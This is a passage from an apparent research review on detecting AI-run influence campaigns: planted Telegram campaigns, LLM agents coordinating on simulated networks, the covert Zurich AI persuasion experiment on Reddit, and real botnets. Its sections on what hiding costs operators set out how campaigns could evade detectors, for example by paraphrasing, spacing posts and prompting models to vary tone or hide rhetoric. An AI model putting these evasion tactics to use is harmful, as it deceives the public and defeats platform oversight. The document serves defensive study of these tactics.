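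Another limitation is that, even in the hardest configurations, every channel restated the same claim within six hours, exactly the period the semantic detector searches. Spreading each claim over a full day would put more than half of the pairs outside that period. The operator could also give each account a different argument. In the driving-charge example, the nurse could write only about getting to work and the grandfather only about asthma. Both posts would support the charge but might not be similar enough to count as a match.

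Other details of the test may have made detection look too easy. The planted channels' cover posts were based on the same day's headlines, mostly from Russian state outlets, so they may have resembled each other too. The campaign channels also had only two weeks of history. Real operators often use older accounts, although a sudden change of subject on an old account might attract attention.

### Which real channels the detectors flagged

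For each detector, Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the cut-off to catch 80% of a campaign's channels and counted how many real channels it also flagged. The semantic detector flagged at most 0.3% of real channels for every campaign with four messages a day, but 16.6% for the quiet campaign in the channels' own voices. In that campaign, it flagged about 32 real channels along with 8 campaign channels, a precision of 20%.

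Precision would be much lower on a larger platform. If ten campaign channels were hidden among 10,000 instead of about 200, the same rates would produce 8 correct detections and roughly 1,660 false positives. Even a false positive rate of 0.3% would produce about 30, so only about a fifth of the flagged channels would belong to the campaign.

The false positives were also uneven across political perspectives:

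| Perspective | Real channels that the semantic detector wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran and its allies | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian or Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

The groups with high rates contain many channels that relay the same news agencies or repeat each other, so their content is similar enough to look like a campaign. The pattern also depends on the detector and the circumstances. During the war, the word-overlap detector reversed it, flagging five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and only 8% of Palestinian or Arab ones. Eight channels is a small sample, but the reversal shows that a platform cannot assume a detector will always treat the same communities badly. It would have to measure the errors for each detector and each period.

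Some of the false positives may be correct detections, because the test counts every real channel as innocent. Earlier research that Antonakaki and Ioannidis cite found that channels linked to the Kremlin acted as a coordinated communication system during the war in Ukraine. As with Twitter's control accounts, an undiscovered campaign among the real channels would make the measured precision too low.

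### When a model writes the background too

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also planted campaigns in a simulation of the same Telegram channels. The simulation replayed the real messages of 20 state-affiliated channels, such as Russian state media and the Israeli army's official channel. The same Qwen model simulated 100 other channels, writing or forwarding messages based on each channel's description, eight of its real posts and a feed of recent messages.

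The simulation was realistic in some ways. Its daily number of posts about the conflict had a correlation of 0.86 with the real number, compared with 0.64 for a simple statistical model that posts more when official sources do. On the first day of the war, the simulated channels more than doubled their output about the conflict without being told that the war had started, though real output rose more than tenfold. The writing was less convincing. A simple classifier distinguished simulated posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96.

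All five detectors failed in this setting. The semantic detector had found paraphrased campaigns perfectly in the real data, but for a similar campaign here its AUC was 0.61 in one run and 0.58 in another. Catching 80% of the campaign channels meant also flagging between 62 and 72 of the 120 innocent ones.

Part of the reason is that the campaign channels published about 45 cover posts a day, not ten, but the main reason is that the simulated background was so uniform. One model had written nearly all of it in response to the same news, so even the innocent channels looked like a campaign. The median simulated channel had a semantic score of 6.1, about 40 times the 0.14 for the real channels over the same week. The score adds up a channel's ties to the five most similar channels, so 6.1 means that each post had on average more than one match in each of those five. In the real data, there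 was about one match in each for every 36 posts.

Real platforms could move in this direction as more honest people write with AI, and semantic detectors would then lose some power. But a 40-fold difference is probably an extreme case, because a single model made every decision in the simulation. Real users choose different models, give them different instructions and bring their own opinions.

The simulated campaign also persuaded some of its audience. In some runs, innocent channels saw the campaign's posts in their feeds. They hardly ever forwarded these posts, but 10 to 15 channels per run restated the claim in their own posts. No channel did so when the campaign stayed outside everyone's feeds. In each of the two runs with paraphrased messages, the semantic detector flagged 11 of the 15 channels that had restated the claim (73%) and about 51% of the other innocent channels.

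Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that the channels a campaign influences are among those most likely to be mistaken for its members. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, partly because it comes from a detector that nobody would use, since it flags half of all innocent channels. The researchers also gave each campaign channel followers with a similar perspective where they could, so those followers may have resembled the campaign before it persuaded them. Comparing the followers' scores before and after exposure would separate persuasion from prior similarity. On a real platform, timing might also help, since persuaded users start repeating a claim only after seeing it.

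The failure also shows a risk in testing detectors against simulated swarms, as Schroeder and colleagues propose. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger simulator, built to trace how exposure to a campaign changes simulated opinions. It can run campaigns among up to 100,000 agents and record who posted what and who saw it. Before using it to test detectors, researchers would have to check that its ordinary users differ from each other as much as real people do, because otherwise a good detector could look useless.

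### Pooling per-post scores

Another approach is to score each post for machine authorship and then look for unusual concentrations of high scores. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, used an OpenAI GPT model to write campaign messages and planted them in streams of real posts. Several detectors then scored every message. The best was based on RoBERTa, an older and fairly small language model that researchers often train to classify text. When Grimme grouped the scores by user, period and topic, the planted campaigns produced clear patterns.

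The method builds on the 2023 study of unreliable classifiers, which Grimme co-wrote. The 2023 team wanted to replace programs that grouped posts by similar wording, because language models had made the wording too varied. The newer study adds grouping by user and topic.

The earlier detector, which flags 20% of human posts and 40% of machine posts, also shows why the grouping matters. Suppose forty fake posts about the driving charge appear among 10,000 posts on a city's social network. The detector would flag about 2,008 posts, compared with about 2,000 if people had written them all. The total normally varies by about 40 through chance, so nobody would notice the extra eight. Now suppose all forty fake posts appear in one night, when real people write only 20 posts about the charge. Of those 60 posts, the detector would flag about 20, compared with about 12 if people had written them all.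 A count that high would occur by chance in only about one in 100 such groups.

One in 100 is still too often for a system that checks thousands of combinations of topic, user and hour. An analyst would need a larger concentration, or a second sign such as several suspicious accounts appearing on the same night. A campaign that spreads its posts thinly across many topics and days would also be much harder to detect.

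The method works only if the per-post scores are at least slightly informative. In *When Detection Fails*, several detectors did no better than chance on tweets from a fine-tuned model, and pooling such scores adds no information. Campaign messages from a standard GPT model are easier to detect. A useful next test would be to plant messages from a model fine-tuned on the same stream of posts and keep that model's output out of the detector's training data.

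Grimme also applied the method to posts about the 2024 American presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity across users, periods and new topics. As with the other election studies without labels, these findings are useful for deciding where to look, but they cannot be used to calculate a true-positive rate or determine how much of the activity was deceptive.

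Even the increase is sensitive to the detector's errors. With the 20% and 40% rates above, a rise in flagged posts from 22% to 24% would suggest that the machine-written share had doubled from 10% to 20%. But the same rise would occur with no new machine-written posts if the false-positive rate went up from 20% to just over 22%. A change of that size is possible because people write differently as an election approaches, for instance by repeating slogans. A more accurate detector would be less vulnerable to such shifts. Researchers could also check for them by running the detector on posts from an election before chatbots existed.

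### Traces that AI agents leave by themselves

In these tests, the researchers decided how the campaign accounts would coordinate. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) instead let AI agents choose their own actions on a simulated social network. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ran all 50 accounts. Ten promoted a political candidate and a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other forty, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed, played ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts.

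The researchers ran each of three versions three times. In the first, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they reviewed their results every five rounds and adopted a joint strategy.

| Trace | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' reposts that boosted a teammate | 82% | 96% | 94% | not applicable |
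| Average similarity in meaning between posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what pairs of accounts reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The campaign agents left strong traces of coordination even when they did not know who their teammates were. Each agent's nine teammates made up 18% of the other accounts but received 82% of its reposts. The agents could probably recognise suitable posts by the hashtag. Adding a joint strategy changed little, so an operator may not need a central plan to get coordinated behaviour, and a defender may be able to detect that behaviour without evidence of a plan.

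Orlando and colleagues describe the coordination as emerging without explicit guidelines, which is true of the first version. According to their appendix, however, the instructions for the second version included explicit directions to coordinate. The increase from 82% to 96% is therefore weaker evidence of spontaneous cooperation than it seems.

The comparison with ordinary accounts also exaggerates the traces. Ten agents with the same model, the same goal and nearly the same instructions will write similar posts whether or not they cooperate, while the ordinary accounts had varied profiles and opposing politics. Ten sincere supporters of one candidate would also resemble each other more than a mixed crowd does, so the twenty sympathetic accounts would have been a fairer baseline.

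More importantly, the agents' goal gave them no reason to hide. An operator worried about detection could tell them to repost outsiders most of the time and never to boost the same post twice. The experiment shows that cooperating agents leave traces by default, but finding out which traces remain when agents try to hide would require rerunning it with a detector that the agents are told to avoid.

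### Accounts that are too consistent

A model that follows the same persona for months might also be more consistent than a person. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, suggests using this consistency as a sign of automation. Olejnik gave eight political personas to four small language models that can run on a user's own computer. One persona was far-right, aggressive and sarcastic. Each model answered 180 discussions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Half of the 11,520 replies responded to the original post, and half to the comment that had won the argument.

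Another language model then rated how clearly each reply expressed the persona's ideology. For four of the eight personas, the standard deviation of the ratings was at most 6% of their average across all topics, models and reply types. For the least consistent persona, a far-right one with an empathetic and analytical manner, it was 23%. The ratings also depended more on the persona than on the model, so this signal might survive if an operator switched models.

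Committed human partisans also bring the same views to every subject, and Olejnik did not measure how consistent they are. If their ratings also vary by 6%, the signal is useless for judging the accounts that argue most about politics. The rating model also had information about which persona each reply was supposed to express, which a defender would not have. A basic test would be to rate the comments of long-standing r/ChangeMyView members without that information and compare the spread with that of model-run accounts.

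An operator could also make a persona less consistent by telling the model to have bad days, change its mind occasionally or post about football. Olejnik also proposes more active checks, such as asking a suspicious account the same question in different words or testing whether it remembers details of its claimed life. These may be harder to evade, but they require an investigator to talk to each account, so they can't be used to scan a whole platform. Conversations might still be a good place to look, because the far-left and far-right personas produced extreme content in 42% to 64% of replies to an original post, depending on the model, and in 69% to 85% of replies to a counter-argument.

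### What hiding costs the operator

A signal that the operator can avoid may still be useful if avoiding it makes the campaign less effective. An operator loses almost nothing by rewording posts, so searching for identical text will probably catch only careless operators. Leaving out links hurts a campaign that exists to bring readers to fake news sites. Slowing down hurts a campaign that aims to dominate a conversation within a day, as with the Storm-1516 stories, but matters much less when the operator has months. None of these studies measured how much influence a campaign loses by hiding, so the last column of the table is inference.

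| Signal | What defeats it | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | A new paraphrase for each account | Almost nothing |
| Shared links | Leaving out the link | Direct traffic to a website |
| Synchronised posting | Spreading posts over six hours | A sudden burst that could make a topic trend |
| Word overlap | Vague claims and few accounts weaken it | A memorable story with names that people can search for |
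| Semantic similarity | One vague message per channel a day; probably also more filler or a different argument for each account (both untested) | Three-quarters of the messages, or the appearance that many people independently make the same claim |
| Concentrations of high per-post scores | A model fine-tuned to write like real users, or posts spread thinly over topics and days (neither tested with pooling) | The convenience of a standard chatbot, or the effect of many posts at once |
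| Accounts that boost each other | Instructions to repost mostly outsiders (untested) | Early reposts that make a message look popular |
| Unusual consistency | Instructions to vary views and tone (untested) | Some control over the message |

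## Comparing a whole community's writing with a baseline

A defender can also treat a whole community's writing as one body of text and compare it with a baseline. More of it may be machine-written than a year ago, or members may argue differently from how people usually do. Neither comparison requires classifying individual posts, so the defender doesn't have to accuse anyone on weak evidence, but a positive result doesn't identify anyone either.

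### Estimating the machine-written share

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated how much of a collection of peer reviews a language model had written or substantially rewritten. They treat the collection as a mixture of two sources. If α is the machine-written share, P(x) is the probability that a person writes sentence x, and Q(x) is the probability that a model does, the sentence appears with probability:

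(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)

The estimate is the value of α that makes the whole collection most probable, which means maximising this sum over all its sentences:

Σ log((1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x))

The researchers estimated P from reviews that people submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, before ChatGPT's release. They estimated Q from reviews that a model wrote when given the papers and the reviewing instructions. They counted how often each adjective appeared in the human and machine sentences. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities for each adjective it contains and each adjective it lacks.

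The estimate is easy to work out by hand for a single adjective. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 21 of every 1,000 machine sentences. If it appears in 3 of every 1,000 sentences in a new batch, the best estimate of the machine share is (3 − 1) / (21 − 1), or 10%. In actual reviews for ICLR 2024, "meticulous" was about 35 times as common as before.

On test mixtures from three conferences, the estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share, while the best per-document detector tested was off by up to 11.2 points. Liang and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT had substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences in ICLR 2024 reviews and 16.9% of those for EMNLP 2023, a language-technology conference. Reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant increase. Having ChatGPT correct only spelling and grammar barely raised the estimate,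 but when it expanded a reviewer's notes into a full review, the method counted almost all of the text as substantially modified.

The method is meant for collections of texts, but *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) uses it to decide which individual reviews are AI-assisted. This loses the method's main advantage, avoiding the limits on judging a single text.

### Correcting an ordinary detector's count

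An analyst who knows a per-post detector's error rates can also use it to estimate a share. Some of its flags are machine-written posts that it caught, and the rest are human posts that it wrongly flagged. Solving for the machine-written share gives:

share = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The same calculation works with a detector's flags in place of the word "meticulous". Suppose a detector flags 6% of the comments in a city's online forum. If it wrongly flags 1% of human comments and correctly flags 80% of machine-written ones, the true share of machine-written comments is (0.06 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or 6.3%.

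The result depends heavily on the error rates. If the detector catches only 40% of comments from the models the forum's members use, the same 6% implies a share of 12.8%. If it wrongly flags 3% of human comments instead of 1%, the share is only 3.9%.

Errors matter most when the true share of machine-written text is small. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) reports tests of the mixture method on collections with no machine-written text, which produced estimates of 0.8%, 1.2% and 2.0%, depending on the category of text. An error of that size could easily hide a campaign that wrote 1% of a community's comments.

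### Measurements on the web and Reddit

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and left out pages with little text. They used pages from before 2022, when machine-written text was rare, to help estimate how often their detectors wrongly flag different kinds of page, and labelled benchmarks to estimate how much AI text the detectors miss. The estimated share was 29.5% on .com sites and 5.8% on .gov sites.

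The estimates for Reddit are lower. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) ran Fast-DetectGPT on comments from 51 large communities between January 2022 and December 2024. It analysed only comments of at least 250 tokens, about 9 million of the 38 million collected, and counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector gave it a probability of at least 99%. The highest monthly share was 8.46%, in r/teenagers in February 2023. Discussion communities, including r/ChangeMyView, had the lowest shares, peaking at 1.28% in r/politics.

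These figures are probably too low overall, because the strict cut-off misses a lot of machine text and the researchers did not correct for that. Some individual figures could still be too high. La Cava and colleagues attribute the consistently high share in r/teenagers to early adoption, but their data begin eleven months before ChatGPT's release. If the share was already high in those months, the detector was probably misclassifying some teenagers' writing as machine text.

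Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compare average detector scores in 2021–22 and 2024–25 instead of classifying documents. They also compare the change in communities where people ask for information with the change in hobby communities. If a detector always scores some group of writers too high, the same error appears in both periods and cancels out.

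Posts in the informational communities became more machine-like by 0.053 score units relative to the hobby communities. To turn this into a share of posts, Ibrahim and Zaki divide it by the gap between the average scores of machine and human posts. The gap is 2.48 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gives 2.1%. For GLM-5.2, a 2026 model whose posts are harder to detect, the gap is 1.56, which gives 3.4%.

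Comments showed no such rise, but this is weak evidence that people wrote them. For three of the four models Ibrahim and Zaki tried, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.66 on comments. Binoculars did better, but could not reliably detect comments from two of the models.

In the same study, the average score of posts fell between the two periods in every group of communities, by 0.102 in the informational ones and 0.155 in the hobby ones. An analyst who used only the informational communities and the GPT-4o gap would calculate that the machine-written share had fallen by 4 percentage points, which is impossible if it started near zero. The writing on Reddit had drifted by about two or three times as much as the effect the study was designed to measure.

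### Why a rise shows adoption, not a campaign

All of these increases could have happened without a coordinated campaign. Visokay and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of the web's increase to the least connected sites, a group that includes a German hair salon and a dog-walking service in Louisville. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), about 18% of the text in consumer complaints and up to 24% in press releases was AI-assisted by late 2024. In the peer reviews, the estimated share was higher within three days of the deadline, which suggests that reviewers were using AI to save time.

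Honest use of language models can also make strangers' writing more similar. For each paper, Liang and colleagues compared the review closest in meaning to the average of that paper's reviews with the one furthest from it. The closest reviews had a higher estimated machine share. Similarity between accounts is therefore weaker evidence of coordination in communities where many people use the same models, as the simulated Telegram channels showed in an extreme form.

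The share of machine-written text is more informative when an analyst can compare it across groups. If the share doubled in a week among new accounts discussing the driving charge, but stayed the same for other topics and older accounts, general adoption of chatbots would be a poor explanation. Finding that machine text was concentrated among a few accounts would not be enough to show coordination. La Cava and colleagues found that machine text on Reddit often comes from a small fraction of users, and a few enthusiastic chatbot users would produce the same pattern.

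A flat share doesn't rule out a campaign either. The operators may write their own posts, use a model the detector can't recognise, or post too little to affect the total.

### The rhetorical-skill proposal

In 2025, a participant in an online forum suggested looking for bots by measuring how many commenters argue skilfully but rely on fallacies. Most people are not very skilled at rhetoric, so a discussion with unusually many such commenters may contain bots. A defender would first establish the normal ratio for a topic. In the proposer's example, there are ten unskilled arguers for every skilled one, and a tenth of the skilled ones use fallacies in bad faith. About 9 in 1,000 commenters would then normally fit the pattern, and a community with a much higher share would deserve a closer look.

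The proposer admitted that this was based on personal impressions. It remains an untested suggestion, and the figures were only an illustration.

The idea has some appeal because a campaign that tries to persuade people has a reason to argue well but no particular reason to repeat a link or post at a certain minute. But someone would have to establish the normal ratio, which may vary by community and topic. Skilled arguers probably gather in debating communities, and a topic such as gun control may attract practised but unpaid campaigners. Fallacies are also harder to identify than links are to count, and a model that judges them makes errors.

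### The covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView

A secret experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich produced real AI comments on which to test the idea. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used accounts that did not disclose their use of AI to reply to posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating community where people award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view.

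Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they produced each reply. They skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and assigned the rest at random to one of three versions of the system. The models wrote 16 candidate replies for each post, and another model compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one remained. A researcher checked the replies for harmful content. The account posted the winner after a random delay of between 10 minutes and 3 hours, usually about 15 minutes.

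| Version | What the models had to work with | Replies that earned a delta | Regular users with a lower success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 16.8% | 98.7% |
| Personalised | The post, plus the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model guessed from earlier posts | 18.0% | 99.4% |
| Community-aligned | The post; GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 88.9% |

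The corresponding rate for human replies was 2.7%. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, which left 478 for the analysis. They report that no user said they suspected AI had written the comments.

The community's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university told the news site the results would not be published.

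Readers noticed nothing, but Reddit's spam filters shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their comments from other users. This figure comes from another 404 Media report, which Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces. It is unclear which signals triggered the filters, but a spam filter can use information about accounts that readers cannot see.

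The coordination tests in earlier sections would have had little evidence to use. The surviving archive contains 1,532 comments in 1,515 different discussions, so the accounts almost never appeared together. They had no common message, because each reply opposed whatever view the poster held. If they left a common trace in their text, it was probably in how they argued.

### What the comments had in common

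Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments, which came from 33 accounts. (The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 1,783 for the whole experiment.) Meta's Llama 3.3 70B labelled the rhetorical moves in each comment:

| Move | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreeing, correcting or reframing a premise | 93.3% |
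| Citing an external authority, such as a study or a law | 74.8% |
| Conceding or partly agreeing | 72.6% |
| Appealing to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Claiming an identity, such as a profession | 42.9% |

Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the agents disagreed and appealed to external authority far more than humans do, and call these differences the agents' "discursive signature". They take the human levels from two earlier studies of the same community. *Incivility and Rigidity* (Churina and Jaidka, 2024) found that most human comments contain no claim to authority, and that those that do mostly refer to personal experience. *"Reasoning" with Rhetoric* (Verma, Jaidka and Churina, 2024) found that agreement and disagreement are about equally common among people.

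The comparison with Verma and colleagues doesn't support much. They had a list of typical phrases for each move, such as agreement or disagreement, and counted how many different ones appeared anywhere in the human arguments. They found 12 for agreement and 12 for disagreement. This count measures variety rather than frequency, so a community could use 12 phrases of each type even if nearly every comment disagreed with the post.

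The community's rules are an even bigger problem for the disagreement figure. Every direct reply to a post on r/ChangeMyView must challenge or question some part of it. The experiment's pipeline wrote direct replies, so its 93.3% rate is roughly what the rules require, and direct replies by humans might well score just as high.

The figure for external authority is more promising, because no rule requires people to cite studies. It could still reflect the topics the researchers chose, the length of the comments (a median of 226 words) or the tendencies of the labelling model. Jaidka and Ahmed relied on an earlier validation of the same scheme for these rhetorical labels and did not check a new sample by hand.

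They did check the labels for faulty reasoning, which are the closest match to the forum proposal's fallacies. Two people agreed with the model on about 95% of a test sample. The model labelled 43.8% of the comments as judging how common something is from a vivid example, and 20.4% as generalising from a few cases. But the study gives no human rates for these errors, and people arguing online may make them just as often.

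Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI comments with human comments from the same discussions, and they name this as a priority for future work. The study would be fairly simple. For each AI comment, researchers could take a human reply to the same post, of similar length and posted at about the same time, and label both without knowing which was which. They could then calculate the rates for each account and check whether the 33 stood out. To test the forum proposal, they would also need to check whether the community's overall ratio changed when the experiment began and returned to normal when it ended.

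### How a small campaign disappears in an average

Even a real difference in rhetoric may be invisible in a community's average. Suppose bots write 0.5% of the comments and cite outside sources in 95% of them, while people do so in 40% of theirs. The community's rate then rises from 40% to 40.275%. With n independent comments, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is:

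√(0.4 × 0.6 / n)

The rise equals three standard errors when n is about 286,000 comments. The bots would have written around 1,430 of those, close to the number in the Zurich archive. If the analyst also has to estimate the human rate from an earlier period, they need about 571,000 comments from each period.

| Share of comments from bots | Rise in the community's rate | Comments needed, if the human rate is known |
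|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.275 points | 286,000 |
| 1% | 0.55 points | 71,000 |
| 5% | 2.75 points | 2,900 |
| 20% | 11 points | 180 |

Collecting more comments doesn't help if the baseline moves. The human rate would have to vary by no more than a small fraction of a percentage point, and a widely reported new study could push it up by more than 0.275 points in a day. The drift in Ibrahim and Zaki's detector scores also makes such stability unlikely. The forum proposal is therefore better suited to detecting bots that have largely taken over a discussion than a few dozen accounts in a big community.

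The same trait is much easier to see in a single account, because averaging it with everyone else's comments dilutes the signal two-hundredfold. The 33 accounts in the archive wrote an average of 46 comments each. For 46 comments, the standard error is 7.2 percentage points, so a rate of 95% is 7.6 standard errors above the human rate of 40%.

However, that calculation assumes everyone cites sources at the same rate, and some people cite one in almost every comment. If personal rates average 40% with a standard deviation of 20 points, an account at 95% is only about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. If the rates follow a bell curve, roughly one person in 200 would look that extreme. Among 10,000 regular members, that is about 50 innocent people, which is more than the number of accounts in the experiment.

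Combining the trait with another signal would reduce mistakes. If the bots were all new, an analyst could compare only new accounts. Among 500 new accounts, two or three people would have such an extreme rate, so 15 or 20 would be hard to explain by chance. Checking for contradictions might also help, since an account that claims to be a nurse in one comment and a lawyer in the next is suspicious whatever the community's baseline is.

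Judging accounts' skill by the deltas they earn has the same problem. About 1.3% of regular users did at least as well as the average for the generic replies. In a community with 1,000 such users, a persuasiveness test set at that level would flag around 13 of the best debaters.

### Whether AI arguments stay recognisable

A baseline test also depends on the bots' style being reasonably stable, and studies of AI persuasion have reached conflicting results about that style. Verma and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 used fewer kinds of authority phrase than people did, whereas Jaidka and Ahmed report that the Zurich accounts relied on authority more than people do. In *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026), three older models replied to posts from r/ChangeMyView. Nearly all the replies expressed trust in the poster, often by opening with a phrase like the paper's title, while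 trust was among the rarest signals in human comments that earned deltas. A detector trained to find polite, trusting bots might have missed the more combative Zurich accounts.

Some differences between AI and human writing seem to persist even when the AI is given personas. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) compared 120 human Reddit threads with AI simulations of them. On its scale of positive sentiment, the first 15 human comments in each thread averaged 0.147 and standard AI comments averaged 0.295. Giving the AI commenters personas reduced their average to 0.219, about halving the gap. An operator can therefore remove much of this difference with a better prompt.

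Readers are not good at noticing what remains. In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), participants saw a real Reddit conversation next to a simulated one and had to pick the real one. They were wrong 39% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The prompt only asked the models to behave like Reddit users and gave them no personas. The most successful participants mainly mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm and humour, and some noticed too much agreement, both of which a prompt can address.

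Operators can also ask a model to hide its rhetoric. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik et al., 2026) tested whether models could recognise persuasive texts after other models had rewritten them in several ways. The F1 score was about 20% lower on average than for the human originals when the instruction was to make the persuasion subtler, but nearly 10% higher than for human texts when the models wrote persuasive texts freely. The test concerned persuasion, not AI authorship, but it suggests that a measure of rhetorical skill would mainly catch operators who don't ask the model to hide that skill. An operator could avoid the forum proposal's signal just as easily by asking for clumsier arguments, with a few digressions and no bullet points.

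Blending in may make an AI account less persuasive. In the Zurich experiment, the version fine-tuned to match the community's style earned deltas about half as often as the other two, though still about three times as often as people did. This is some of the only field evidence for the effect, and it is not conclusive, because the fine-tuned version used only GPT-4o while the others also drew on models from Anthropic and Meta. The public archive doesn't record which version wrote which comment, so nobody outside the team can check whether the fine-tuned comments looked more human.

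Honest AI use could hide a campaign without any effort from the operator. Suppose AI comes to write 20% of the community's honest comments, and these cite outside sources 95% of the time, as the bots' comments do. The share of honest comments that cite outside sources would then rise from 40% to 51%. This 11-point rise is 40 times the one the bots caused in the earlier example. Looking at individual accounts would not solve this, since a member who drafts every comment with a chatbot could have the same citation rate as a bot.

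## Real AI campaigns: what gave them away

In the AI campaigns where the first clue is publicly known, it was usually a mistake by the operator or a similarity between accounts, and never a per-post detector's score.

| Campaign | First clue | What supported it | Did per-post detection help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox8, over a thousand Twitter accounts (2023) | ChatGPT refusals posted by mistake | Shared websites, mutual replies and retweets | No, classifiers failed |
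| At least 400 X accounts posting about the Trump administration (2024–25) | Similar profiles and posting behaviour | Shared creation dates, reused photos, one chatbot error message | The investigators reported no such test |
| Four accounts on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents (February 2026) | A huge number of comments | Gaps of seconds between their comments | It could not, since AI agents were the forum's intended users |
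| A Russian front organisation and seven fake journalists run from Iran (October 2026) | Unclear | The operators' ChatGPT use, matched to published material | Probably little, since people wrote much of the material |
| Agent-run campaigns from Iran, China and Israel (September 2026) | Unclear | Officials and researchers traced the operators but gave few details | Unclear |

### Mistakes and matching profiles

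Yang and Menczer found the fox8 botnet because some of its accounts had posted messages in which ChatGPT refused a request. According to the Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, the accounts used stolen images, promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites, and replied to and retweeted each other. A refusal exposes only the account that posts it, but the shared websites and mutual replies can lead an investigator to accounts that never posted one.

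In 2023, text classifiers could not distinguish the fox8 accounts from human ones. That result may be out of date, because fox8 seems to have posted ordinary chatbot text, which GPTZero later recognised well even in tweets. Chatbot refusals are probably becoming less useful for detection, since an operator can discard any post containing one of a few stock phrases.

Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes a network that was harder to find. Alethea, which sells software for detecting influence operations, identified at least 400 X accounts that mostly praised figures in the Trump administration. The accounts posted only replies to people outside the network, often 5 to 15 minutes after the original post, and never linked to outside websites. Many replies called the press secretary Karoline Leavitt "honest" and "transparent", but the sentences around those words varied.

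Alethea's software detected the coordination mainly through account details and posting behaviour. Most of the accounts were created in batches on a few days, and some shared a profile picture. Shared creation dates can be strong evidence of coordination. If one in 1,000 accounts in a discussion dates from any given day, the chance that a group of forty unrelated accounts contains three from the same day is only about 1%. A major news event can make many people join at once, but Alethea found none large enough to explain these dates.

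The network's schedule is weaker evidence. Its accounts posted mostly between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Eastern time and rarely on weekends, which Alethea considers a sign of coordination. But accounts that reply to journalists and influencers within minutes will partly follow those people's working hours.

Rewording made the rest of the network harder to find, as expected from the planted campaigns. The accounts published about 390 posts a day in total, or roughly one each. At that rate, the semantic detector in the TeleTwin study could no longer reliably rank campaign channels at the top.

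The accounts also contradicted themselves and each other. One praised the television presenter Rachel Maddow and later attacked her. When the Justice Department announced in July 2025 that it would not release a "client list" from the Jeffrey Epstein case, part of the network defended the decision and part condemned it. Alethea thinks the language model's output followed the mood of online discussion instead of a fixed script. This network would have evaded the test Olejnik proposed, which looks for suspiciously consistent accounts, so analysts may need to look for unusually inconsistent accounts as well.

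One account posted an error message that Alethea reproduced word for word using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests that this model wrote at least some of the posts. When Alethea asked Gemini about the message, it attributed it to a Google model, but that answer may be a guess. Alethea's report doesn't describe testing a per-post detector, so it is unclear whether one would have worked.

Alethea has a commercial interest in such discoveries, so outside evidence is important. X suspended at least 70 of the accounts during the investigation, which gives the finding some support but does not establish that the other 330 or so belonged to the same operation.

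### Volume and timing on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened in January 2026, is meant only for AI agents. A perfect detector of machine-written text would flag almost every account there, so Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, had to use other signals to find accounts that were manipulating the forum.

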